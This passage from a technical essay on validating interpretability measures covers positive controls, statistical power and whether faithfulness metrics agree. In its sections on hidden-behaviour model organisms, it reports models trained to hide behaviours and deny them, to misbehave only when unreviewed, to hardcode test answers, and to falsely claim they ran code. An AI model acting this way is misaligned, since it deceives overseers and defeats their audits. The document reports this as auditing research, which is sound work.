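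One of the tools was the logit lens, which translates a layer's activations into words as if they came from the last layer. Its ability to find the rule improved most in the models that had regained the most general ability. A tool can therefore fail a positive control because planting the rule had side effects on the model, even when the rule is there.

### Networks built around a known algorithm

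Researchers can't use a planted shortcut to test a claim about a circuit, because they don't know which components carry the shortcut out. Instead, they first write an algorithm in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A compiler called Tracr then turns the program into transformer weights, so the source code specifies what every component does.

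Tracr's weights are unrealistic, and a measure might succeed or fail on them for that reason alone. The InterpBench benchmark therefore trains a new transformer to copy each compiled one. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes how the training aligns the new network with the compiled circuit and penalises contributions from components outside that circuit. The paper used networks trained this way to assemble 84 circuits with 163 labelled components.

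*MIB* (2025), another benchmark, trained a network of this kind to pick out indirect objects, such as "Mary" in "John gave a drink to Mary". The network has six layers with four attention heads each, and training took 70 hours on one GPU. Because the circuit is known in advance, researchers can compute a method's precision (the share of the components it reports that belong to the circuit) and recall (the share of the circuit's components that it reports).

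Suppose the true circuit has 6 of the 24 heads, and a method reports 8 heads, 4 of them correct. Its precision is 4/8 = 0.50 and its recall is 4/6 = 0.67. Picking 8 heads at random would include 2 correct ones on average, giving a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 0.33. A method that reported all 24 heads would get a perfect sufficiency score, because no heads would be left to overwrite, but its precision would be 0.25.

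The mechanism is known most reliably in these networks, but they are the least like the models people want to understand. Their training pushes the whole task into a clearly bounded circuit. A natural network isn't trained this way and may spread the task thinly over many components. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that no established way is known to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers, so researchers can't yet check how much this difference matters.

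### Language models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. The team planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An investigator agent, itself a language model, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. It did this 16 times per model with each set of tools.

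With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generates many varied text openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points in models with the stronger training.

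These scores describe the tool and the agent together. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder gave the agent a good clue, features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To validate the tool, a researcher should also score its raw output.

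Researchers who use a planted model should confirm that it still shows the planted behaviour. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used smaller models from the same suite in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They set a minimum strength for the behaviour in advance and tested the seven models they selected using that threshold.

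### Pairs of models known to differ

Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety questionnaire gained support because patients with anxiety states scored highest on it. Psychologists call this a known-groups comparison. To run one on neural networks, researchers need models that differ in the property being measured and ideally in nothing else.

Kane and colleagues trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review the answers. One ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, for example, and another left out obvious risks. They trained a well-behaved control for each. Ten kinds of trick prompt, with 100 responses per model, did not distinguish the misbehaving copies from their controls.

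Their own measure did better. It fine-tunes a model on open examples of the behaviour but updates only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters, and then computes

R = behaviour score after training the fraction p / behaviour score after training all of them

A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer parameters to show it openly. With 5% of parameters, all five misbehaving copies showed their behaviour more than their controls did. Kane and colleagues then dropped the controls and tried every behaviour on every misbehaving copy. The measure identified the right behaviour in four of the five. It failed on laziness, which none of the copies, including the lazy one, learned easily.

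They also used a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it couldn't have run. An earlier search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that make the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. At p = 5%, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

The best fraction of parameters varied, however, from 3–10% for most of the planted behaviours to 15–25% when the team compared Gemma's tendency to express distress with that of two other models. Every model learns the behaviour if the fraction is too large, and none does if it is too small. An auditor who doesn't know the answer has to choose the fraction using one group of known cases and test it on another, rather than pick whichever fraction gives the clearest separation.

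A measure must also put the two groups in the right order, not just separate them. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, gave two models hard science questions with a hint in the prompt, and kept only the questions where the hint changed the answer. Four language models judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. By this standard, 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's chains of thought were faithful, compared with 54.3% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's.

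One of the measures they were testing, KL-Nec, compares the model's probabilities for the answer A with and without access to the chain of thought C, given the prompt P:

KL-Nec = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If hiding the chain of thought changes the answer a lot, the model was presumably using it, so the more faithful model should score higher. KL-Nec scores differed significantly between the models, but Qwen, the more faithful one, scored lower. A researcher who looked only at the two-sided p-value would have counted this as a success. The gradient-based and entropy-based measures ranked the models correctly.

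Jia and colleagues don't identify the cause. One possibility is that KL-Nec partly reflects how well a model can answer without reasoning. Suppose two models each give their answer a probability of 0.9 after reasoning, but without the reasoning one gives it 0.6 and the other 0.3. If we treat all other answers as a single alternative, their scores are 0.33 and 1.15 bits, even if their chains of thought are equally honest.

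A single pair is also weak evidence for the measures that passed. A measure that ordered models at random would get one pair right half the time, but all five of five independent pairs only 1 time in 32. These two models differ in size and training as well, so a measure of something other than faithfulness could have ranked them correctly. And acknowledging a hint is only one sign of faithfulness.

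### The calibration ladder

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, recommends putting both kinds of control on the same scale as the result. The ladder has four rungs, from the bottom up:

1. the floor, which is the score when there is no signal at all
2. the matched null
3. the measurement itself
4. the positive band, which is the range of scores from cases known to have the property

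A measurement close to the null is evidence of absence only if the range of positive-control scores lies clearly above the null. Researchers should recheck the controls in every new setting and report the minimum detectable effect with any null result.

The procedure comes from a study of how refusal works in four open models. Part of the study tested whether the direction in a model's activations that separates refusing from complying lies in a "moral subspace", spanned by three directions that distinguish moral content. The score is the share of a direction's length that falls inside the subspace.

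In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the positive control failed at the last token before the answer. Known moral directions, each tested against a subspace built without it, scored between 0.40 and 0.47. These scores were below 0.557, the 95th percentile for random directions with the same covariance as the activations. A low score for refusal would therefore have been uninformative, but without the positive control it would have looked like evidence that refusal is unrelated to morality.

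The activations at that token vary in very few directions. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λ are the variances along the principal components. Four equal variances of 1 give 16/4 = 4, while variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 169/103 = 1.6. A random direction in d dimensions typically has about √(3/d) of its length inside a three-dimensional subspace. In 4,096 dimensions that is 0.03, but the participation ratio at this token was 14.7, and √(3/14.7) = 0.45. With so little room, random directions overlap heavily with any subspace. A low participation ratio is only a warning, though. GPT-OSS-20B also had a low one, but its positive control scored 0.53 against a null of 0.48, so the measure could still be used there.

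The paper describes five other cases:

- **A null near the maximum.** In Qwen2.5-7B, one dimension held 59% of the variance and pushed the null up to 0.92, on a scale that ends at 1. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance largely fixed this. OLMo, which has no such dimension, gave the same verdict before and after rescaling.
- **A false alarm about the null.** One dimension of Llama-3.1-8B held 32% of the variance in the text of the request, which seemed to cast doubt on every result for that model. At the token where the model decides, the null was 0.148 and rescaling lowered it only to 0.114, so the measurements there were sound.
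- **A sum that should equal 1.** The contributions of OLMo's components, as a share of their true total, added up to 3.05 because the calculation skipped a normalisation step. The original check required only that the sum be at least 0.90, so it passed. With the step included, the sum was 0.9999.
- **An outcome at its limit.** Text arguing for refusal, inserted into GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, made it refuse 7 of 7 harmless requests. Text arguing for compliance changed 0 of 7 refusals of harmful ones, which suggested that the model could be pushed in only one direction. But it had refused those requests firmly to begin with, and zero out of seven is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/7, or 43%. Stronger arguments reversed 6 of 10 refusals.
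- **A measurement taken too late.** At layer 16, Llama and OLMo differed by 1.03 on a score for how much more easily a model moves towards refusal than away from it. Llama had already made its decision by then. At layer 12, the difference was 0.26.

When an intervention gives erratic results, a second outcome can serve as a positive control to test whether the intervention works. Swapping content between prompts increased Llama's refusals in some cases and decreased them in others. The same swap changed the model's moral judgements consistently, which showed that the intervention worked. The refusals were erratic because Llama already refused 83–100% of the requests.

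All of this comes from one research programme, and each failure was found in only one or two models. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the list includes only mistakes that somebody caught. The list is still good evidence that these failures happen, and checking the order of the rungs takes little effort.

### The minimum detectable effect

Suppose a researcher scores n networks that have a property and n that lack it, and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

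SE = √(σ²/n + σ²/n) = σ√(2/n)

The usual two-sided test at the 5% level reports an effect when the difference exceeds 1.96 SE. If the true difference is exactly 1.96 SE, random error will leave the observed difference below the threshold half the time. To exceed it 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 SE higher, because a normally distributed value has an 80% chance of landing above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So

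MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8σ√(2/n)

With σ = 0.05 and 20 networks in each group, SE is 0.0158 and the MDE is 0.044. If the property shifts the score by 0.02, the experiment will miss it about three times in four. To detect a shift of δ = 0.02 reliably, the researcher needs n = 2(2.8σ/δ)² = 2 × 7² = 98 networks per group. When groups are small, the researcher needs slightly more networks than the formula gives, because σ must also be estimated.

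The sample size must be the number of independent cases of whatever the claim is about. A thousand sentences from one network provide a lot of evidence about that network, but for a claim about networks in general, the sample size is still one.

The MDE is also specific to each outcome. In Reblitz-Richardson's study it was 0.0238 for refusal and 0.0086 for moral judgement, so a shift of 0.02 would be detectable in moral judgement but not in refusal. If one effect exceeds its MDE and another doesn't, showing that the two effects differ still requires a direct test of the difference.

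Researchers can compute the MDE from pilot data before running the full experiment. Reblitz-Richardson cancelled a larger run on Llama after calculating that no feasible number of cases would help, because the outcome was at its ceiling.

### A null result that said little

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) looked for the marks that further training leaves in Qwen3-1.7B. They used a sparse autoencoder to find pairs of features, one in layer 14 and one in layer 22, that tend to be active together, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. They compared two models by dividing the number of links found in both by the number found in either. Repeated training runs with different seeds showed how much the links vary by chance.

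The first test used general text. Runs trained by reinforcement learning had an average similarity of 0.963 to each other. The original model had a similarity of 0.937 to a version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers. Two reinforcement-learning runs differed in about 190 of their 10,000 links, while SFT replaced about 325. The 0.0254 drop in similarity was 15.9 times the standard deviation between runs, and a random dictionary gave nearly the same result. Reinforcement learning made no detectable difference.

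Chen and colleagues then repeated the test on the kind of text the models had trained on, prompts that ask for function calls. Reinforcement learning again made no detectable difference (0.23 standard deviations), although it had raised accuracy on the task from 53% to about 89%. This result alone does not show that the model learned a new skill with hardly any internal change.

The positive control showed that the test could not support that conclusion. SFT, which had stood out clearly on general text, was only 1.06 standard deviations from the average on the task prompts. Similarity between runs varied so much on those prompts that the test could detect only changes of at least 0.0806, about three times the known effect of SFT. Chen and colleagues called this part of the study uninformative and drew no conclusion from it.

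Even 0.0806 is too low for an MDE. It is twice the standard deviation between runs, and an effect of exactly that size would cross the threshold only half the time. If the variation is roughly normal, an effect would have to be about 0.11 to be detected 80% of the time, and an effect of 0.0254 would be detected about 9% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also prove that reruns have the same limit as the Monte Carlo test, so four reruns can't give a p-value below 1/5, however large the effect looks. They later trained 20 SFT runs, and all 20 differed from the original model by more than any two differed from each other, which gives p ≤ 1/21.

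After submitting the paper, they found that building the links on a different type of GPU also changed them, about as much as retraining the model did. When they rebuilt everything on one type of GPU, the SFT result held, but an apparent effect of training length in another method disappeared, and they withdrew that claim.

### Are planted properties easier to find?

A tool that detects planted properties may not detect natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It compared each one's activations with those of the original model on seemingly unrelated text, and an agent could work out the training goal from the differences. A tool that does well on such models may be detecting traces of the narrow training, which might be absent when a model acquires a behaviour in the normal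 way.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They used seven methods to train 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates, mostly within six percentage points of a reference model.

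The success of four interpretability tools still varied widely with the training method. The quirks were often harder to find when the team had mixed them into the model's ordinary training data, and much harder when the model had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Otherwise, the ranking of the training methods changed from one quirk or tool to the next, so researchers can't adjust results from models with planted quirks downward by a standard amount.

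Tests on planted properties can also underestimate how well a method works on natural ones. Wang and colleagues analysed 19 models with the same quirks and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. An undamaged natural model might therefore be easier to interpret than a badly made planted one. The sample is too small to settle the cause, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that planted properties are always easier to detect.

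One partial answer is to vary the strength of the planted property, as technicians do when they dilute a virus sample. Wang and colleagues blend the weights of the original and the planted model:

W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_planted

They do this to keep the planted model realistic, but varying q could also provide a dilution series. Suppose the behaviour appears in 70% of responses at q = 1, 30% at q = 0.5 and 5% at q = 0.25, and a tool finds it in 18, 11 and 1 of 20 runs respectively. The tool stops being reliable somewhere between behaviour rates of 70% and 30%. The researcher should report this limit as a behaviour rate rather than a value of q, because the rate needn't fall in proportion to q.

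Planting the same property in several ways shows how much a result depends on the planting method. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger training. A benchmark with only the first kind of model would have made the tools look more than twice as successful as a benchmark with only the second.

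Blind testing addresses a different problem, that a researcher who knows the answer can usually find support for it in noisy output. For two of their tools, Szablewski and colleagues had one language model guess the quirk without being told it and another grade the guess. For the other two, the grader was told what to look for and scored the tool's output directly. Blinding the investigator doesn't blind the people who build the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models.

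Natural cases, such as Qwen's false claims about running code, avoid the problem of planting, but there are few of them. Researchers know about them because another method had already found them, so they may be the easiest natural cases to detect. For now, researchers who report a null result should name the kinds of positive control that the measure passed and the weakest effect it detected in them.

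## Convergent validity: do different measures agree?

A measure that passes its controls should also agree with other measures of the same property. For example, two faithfulness scores should rank a model's chains of thought in roughly the same order, but often they don't. Before concluding that the scores measure different things, researchers need to rule out the possibility that one or both are mostly noise.

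### Noise limits correlation

Suppose two measures give scores X = T₁ + E₁ and Y = T₂ + E₂, where the Ts are stable and the Es are random errors. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the Ts, they add to the variance of X and Y but not to their covariance. Since a correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, errors pull it towards zero:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

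If two measures have a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, their observed correlation is 0.9 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.58. Even a true correlation of 1 would show up as only 0.65. Psychologists call this effect attenuation.

A researcher who knows the reliabilities can reverse the calculation by dividing 0.58 by 0.65, which gives about 0.9. But when reliabilities are low, this correction magnifies small differences between observed correlations. With reliabilities of 0.15 and 0.10, the divisor is 0.12, so observed correlations of 0.05 and 0.10, which are hard to tell apart, become 0.41 and 0.82.

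The type of reliability must also match the comparison. If the two measures use different texts, the relevant reliability is how consistent each measure's scores are when it is repeated on new texts.

### How repeatable are automated explanation scores?

Researchers who score sparse autoencoder features with language models rarely report reliability. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured it for four scores on about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. All four start with a language model's description of a feature:

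- simulation, where a second model predicts how active the feature is and the score is the correlation with its real activity
- detection, where the second model picks out the texts that activate the feature
- fuzzing, where it judges whether the right words in a text are marked
- purity, which checks whether the texts that activate the feature most express the described concept

They changed one arbitrary choice at a time and computed the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. In the table, the first number is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

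| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Body of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

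Most scores changed little after rewording, though the same model wrote and graded the paraphrases, which may make the scores look more stable than they are. Resampling the texts changed scores far more. The team drew five samples of 10 texts each from the 100 that most activated a feature. One feature received nearly the same description every time, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score stayed at 0.65.

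The near-zero intraclass correlations for simulation partly reflect shifts in the average score between samples. On Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.08 for one sample and 0.52 for another, and this version of the intraclass correlation counts such shifts as error even when they affect all features equally. A correlation between two measures would not be affected by a uniform shift. But the rankings were also unstable, since the ten best features by simulation, detection or purity in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as random picks would.

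Low agreement between corpora is also weaker evidence against a measure, because a feature for Python code really does behave differently on Wikipedia. But this doesn't explain low agreement between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. When features were ranked by simulation score, the top ten on one overlapped with the top ten on the other less than chance would predict.

These reliabilities are too low for the measures to correlate strongly. On Pythia, detection and fuzzing have reliabilities of 0.18 and 0.35 across samples, so if each used its own sample, we would expect their correlation to be at most √(0.178 × 0.349) = 0.25. Averaging over samples makes a score more reliable unless its true reliability is zero. The mean of ten samples has a tenth of the error variance, so detection's reliability would rise to 0.178/(0.178 + 0.0822) = 0.68 and fuzzing's to 0.84, which would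 raise the maximum expected correlation to 0.76.

The type of autoencoder explained less than 7% of the variance in every case except detection on Apertus, where the paper reports both 11% and 15%. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore warn against comparing autoencoders across papers that sampled texts differently.

### Choosing what to compare

Two measures that share most of their steps will agree whether or not they are valid. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), on chain-of-thought faithfulness in different languages, computed three scores from the same interventions and found correlations of at least 0.67 between them. Two of the scores, the change in an answer's probability and the change in its log probability, ranked the cases almost identically. This agreement shows that the choice of formula hardly matters, but it is no evidence that the interventions detect faithfulness, since any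 fault in the interventions would affect all three scores.

A stronger test uses measures that could go wrong in different ways. Two measures could agree just because they share the same texts, judge model, method of deleting information, or autoencoder, so it helps to list what they have in common before comparing them.

Researchers must also choose whether to compare two measures on individual inputs, features, components (as when two circuit-finding methods select attention heads) or whole models. The measures may agree much more at one level than at another. Suppose two judges label chains of thought from three models, and both call 90% of the first model's chains faithful, 50% of the second's and 10% of the third's. The judges rank the models identically, but their labels within each model could still be unrelated, as they would be if each judge picked that share of the chains at random.

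Cohen's kappa measures agreement on yes-or-no labels beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected if the judges labelled independently at their own overall rates. In the example, the judges agree on 82%, 50% and 82% of cases. These rates equal p_e for each model, so kappa is 0 within every model. Pooling the three models gives a p_o of 0.713 and a p_e of 0.5, which raises kappa to 0.43, conventionally called moderate agreement, solely because of differences between the models.

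*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared benchmarks by how they rank models, and reduced the larger benchmark in each pair to the size of the smaller. Comparing rankings is useful for choosing a model, but deciding whether to trust a particular chain of thought requires knowing whether measures agree case by case within one model.

The right statistic for agreement depends on how people will use the measures. A correlation ignores a constant gap between two measures, so it is the wrong choice when people will quote the values themselves. If users only look at the five top-ranked features, the overlap between the two measures' top fives is more relevant than a correlation over thousands of features.

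### Three judges of the same reasoning

Chain-of-thought faithfulness has attracted more of these comparisons than most properties. In the simplest kind, the model's output stays fixed and only the judge changes. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave twelve open models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. Young kept the 10,276 cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and had three classifiers decide whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint:

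- a list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found 74.4% faithful
- a pipeline that passed the cases without a match to a panel of three language models found 82.6% faithful
- Claude Sonnet 4, a language model asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer, found 69.7% faithful

The paper's own breakdown by type of hint implies about 82% for the pattern list, so the first figure is doubtful. The pipeline also contains the pattern list, which guarantees some agreement between those two. The informative comparison is between the pipeline and Sonnet, whose overall kappa was 0.28. Here are the counts for two of the five types of hint, with the highest kappa that the judges' overall rates would have allowed:

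| Hint | Both say faithful | Only pipeline | Only Sonnet | Neither | κ | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else's opinion | 1,095 | 883 | 2 | 54 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| The model's own earlier answer | 179 | 267 | 52 | 152 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

For opinions, the pipeline accepted 97% of cases and Sonnet 54%, so they had to disagree on at least 43%. They agreed almost as much as those rates allowed. Sonnet accepted only 2 of the 56 cases that the pipeline rejected, compared with about 30 if their labels had been unrelated. The low kappa therefore mostly reflects Sonnet's stricter standard. For earlier answers, a difference in strictness doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because each judge accepted many cases that the other rejected.

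Young attributes the gap to the difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. In a typical disputed case, the model writes that a professor suggested B, works through the problem, and then writes that it also arrives at B. The pattern list classifies this as faithful because the text mentions the professor, while Sonnet classifies it as unfaithful because the text presents the professor's view as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible, but Sonnet's seems closer to the usual meaning of faithfulness. The study includes only cases where the model changed its answer to match the hint, so a claim to have reached B independently is probably false.

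The two judges agreed more on the ranking of models than on individual cases, with a rank correlation of 0.67 over the twelve models. With so few models, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.16 to 0.90. The pipeline ranked Qwen3.5-27B first and OLMo-3.1-32B ninth, while Sonnet ranked them seventh and third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% with the pipeline and 74.8% with Sonnet. Yanda Chen and colleagues had earlier reported 39% for it, using different prompts and another version of the model. Comparing such percentages across papers requires checking how each paper defined acknowledgment.

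### Training on one metric and testing on the others

Other metrics test faithfulness by intervening. Contextual metrics measure how the answer changes when the chain of thought is edited. Parametric metrics measure whether the answer changes when the model is edited to unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, compared these metrics by trying to raise them. They sampled several chains of thought per question, trained the model to prefer the ones that scored highest on one metric, and then measured the change in every other metric. If two metrics track the same property, raising one should raise the other. They did this with three models, two sets of questions and two training methods, using four contextual metrics:

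- early answering, which cuts the reasoning short
- filler token, which replaces it with meaningless symbols
- adding mistake, which inserts an error and has the model continue from there
- paraphrasing, which rewords the first part and has the model continue

If a chain of thought is faithful, the first three edits should change the answer, and paraphrasing should not.

Training on a contextual metric raised the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, training on the filler token metric raised the parametric score about 83% as much as training on the parametric metric itself. Training on the adding mistake metric raised it far less. Training on the parametric metric raised contextual scores in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and in 23 of 25 on LogiQA, a set of logic questions.

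The contextual metrics were less consistent with one another. Training on one raised another in 96 of 144 cases (67%). This is odd, because measures with similar procedures should agree more than measures with different ones. Much of the inconsistency involved paraphrasing, which got worse in 8 of the 12 cases when adding mistake was the training target.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the paraphrasing metric rewards invariance and the other three reward sensitivity. A model that ignores its chain of thought gets a perfect paraphrasing score and fails the rest, while a model that reacts to any edit does the opposite. This explanation fits their experiment, in which they merged pairs of Llama models that they had trained on different contextual metrics. All six merged models scored higher than the original model on the three sensitivity metrics but moved further from the ideal paraphrasing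 score of zero. They had apparently become more reactive to all edits, including harmless ones. If so, each metric tests one half of a single requirement for faithfulness, and a model must meet both halves.

Transfer between metrics is also weaker evidence than it seems that they measure a common property, because training changes many things at once. On OpenBookQA, the models' accuracy rose in every configuration, and a general improvement in answering questions might have raised several scores together. On LogiQA, though, average accuracy hardly changed, and gains still carried over between contextual metrics in 51 of 72 cases.

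### Weak correlations with an internal measure

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, built a measure from the model's activations. The model answers a question once directly and once after a chain of thought, and the researchers use a sparse autoencoder to find the features active at the answer in each run. They then remove the shared features from the direct run. Their score, Δp, is how much this lowers the answer's probability.

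Wang and colleagues compared Δp with earlier metrics using Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA. Its rank correlation was about 0.10 with the contextual metrics, 0.25 with a parametric metric and 0.30 with CIE, which compares the model's internal circuits with its written reasoning. They say low correlations are expected because the metrics test different aspects of faithfulness, and they take them as a sign that Δp adds something new.

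That interpretation may be right, but the correlations alone don't support it, since random scores would produce them too. The paper's other experiments are better evidence. Removing the shared features usually lowered the answer's probability much more than removing the same number of random features. On Gemma-2-2B, Δp values from differently configured autoencoders also correlated above 0.8. If we take 0.8 as a rough estimate of Δp's reliability, a contextual metric whose true correlation with Δp was 0.9 would need a reliability of about 0.015 for the observed correlation to be 0.10. Noise alone therefore probably doesn't explain the low correlation. However, nobody has reported these reliabilities for Llama, where Δp sometimes differed by 0.3 between neighbouring layers.

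Two details make the comparison harder to interpret. The study used only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a chain of thought. This excludes the cases where the reasoning mattered most, and a narrower range of cases usually lowers correlations. Also, a high CIE score means low faithfulness, and the paper doesn't mention reversing the scale. If it wasn't reversed, a correlation of 0.30 means the measures mildly disagree.

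The same study contains a clearer case of two scores with different targets. One of its other scores measures how similar the active features are in the two runs. Cases above the median on this overlap score were above the median on Δp 54% of the time, against 50% by chance, even though using the same model, questions and autoencoder should have pushed the two scores towards agreement. The overlap score evidently doesn't measure how much the model relies on the features the runs share.

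### Disagreement over feature attribution

Researchers who explain predictions by scoring input features encountered disagreement between methods earlier. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists and compared popular explanation methods on the same predictions. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, and practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem. One of their measures of agreement was the share of their top k features that two methods have in common. If one method's top five for a loan decision are income, debt, age, postcode and job, and another's include only income and debt from that list, their agreement is 2/5.

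Some researchers responded by grading the methods with metrics, but the metrics disagree too. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ranked 17 saliency methods using 20 metrics of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. For each method, they tested whether the ranks from metrics of the same criterion were more similar than random ranks would be. On images, the ranks passed this test in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP. For four other methods, including gradient times input, they passed in only about 27% of cases, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The type of network and the dataset made little difference. A paper that uses only one or two metrics can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that uses others.

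Two well-known faithfulness metrics, Deletion and Insertion, disagree partly because both need a baseline, the value that stands for a missing pixel. Deletion replaces the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest and measures how fast the class score falls. Insertion starts with a blank image, adds those pixels first, and measures how fast the score rises. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 saliency methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that Deletion's ranking of the methods depended heavily on the baseline.

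Even in a linear model, how we delete a feature can change which feature matters more. Suppose f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is (1, 5). Replacing x₁ with zero changes the output by 3 and replacing x₂ with zero changes it by 5, so x₂ matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by an average of 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so x₁ matters more. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models in general, gradient times input, integrated gradients and two similar methods get the best Deletion scores with a zero baseline, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get the best scores with uniform noise.

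The two baselines suit different target properties, as gradient times input and the plain gradient did earlier, so neither result is a mistake. Here, though, both baselines are used under the same metric name.

### Telling the explanations apart

Low agreement has at least three possible causes, and each one makes different predictions.

| Explanation | What else should be true | How to check |
|---|---|---|
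| Noise | Repeating one measure also gives different results | Estimate both reliabilities, average over repeats, and see whether the correlation rises as the formula predicts |
| One bad measure | It disagrees with several measures that agree with each other, and it fails controls | Run every measure on the same positive and negative controls |
| Several properties under one name | Each measure is reliable and passes controls for its own property, and the disagreements follow a pattern | Predict which cases will cause disagreement, then look at new ones |

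When measures disagree, we can't identify the bad one by checking which measures are in the majority. If A and B correlate at 0.7 and neither correlates with C, C may be broken, or A and B may share a fault. An outside criterion is more useful, like the one Jia and colleagues used to show that KL-Nec ranked two models in the wrong order.

The outside criterion must be precise enough to distinguish a measure's agreement with it from chance. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared several metrics with its own faithfulness labels for individual chains of thought. On logic questions, kappas across four models ranged from 0.06 to 0.30 for adding mistake and from −0.15 to 0.13 for early answering. Random guesses had kappas between −0.15 and 0.02 on the same data, so results like early answering's are hard to distinguish from guessing.

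The evidence best supports the view that "chain-of-thought faithfulness" covers several different properties. Of Young's disputed cases, 883 fell on one side and 2 on the other, which random error can't easily explain. The disagreement was concentrated in cases where a model mentions a hint without depending on it, or depends on it without mentioning it. Some of the metrics may also be bad. The remedy is to name each score after what it tests, such as "mentions the hint" or "answer changes when the reasoning is cut", and to reserve "faithfulness" for claims that several scores support.

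### When high agreement misleads

The attenuation formula assumes that the errors of the two measures are unrelated. If the errors have a common source, agreement can be high even when neither measure is valid. Suppose two faithfulness scores each have a variance of 1, of which 0.1 comes from faithfulness, 0.6 from the length of the chain of thought and 0.3 from separate random noise. The scores correlate at 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, although each correlates with faithfulness at only √0.1 ≈ 0.32. Correcting for noise raises the correlation between the scores to 0.7/0.7 = 1, because each has a reliability of 0.7 and the formula treats the stable bias from length as part of the true score.

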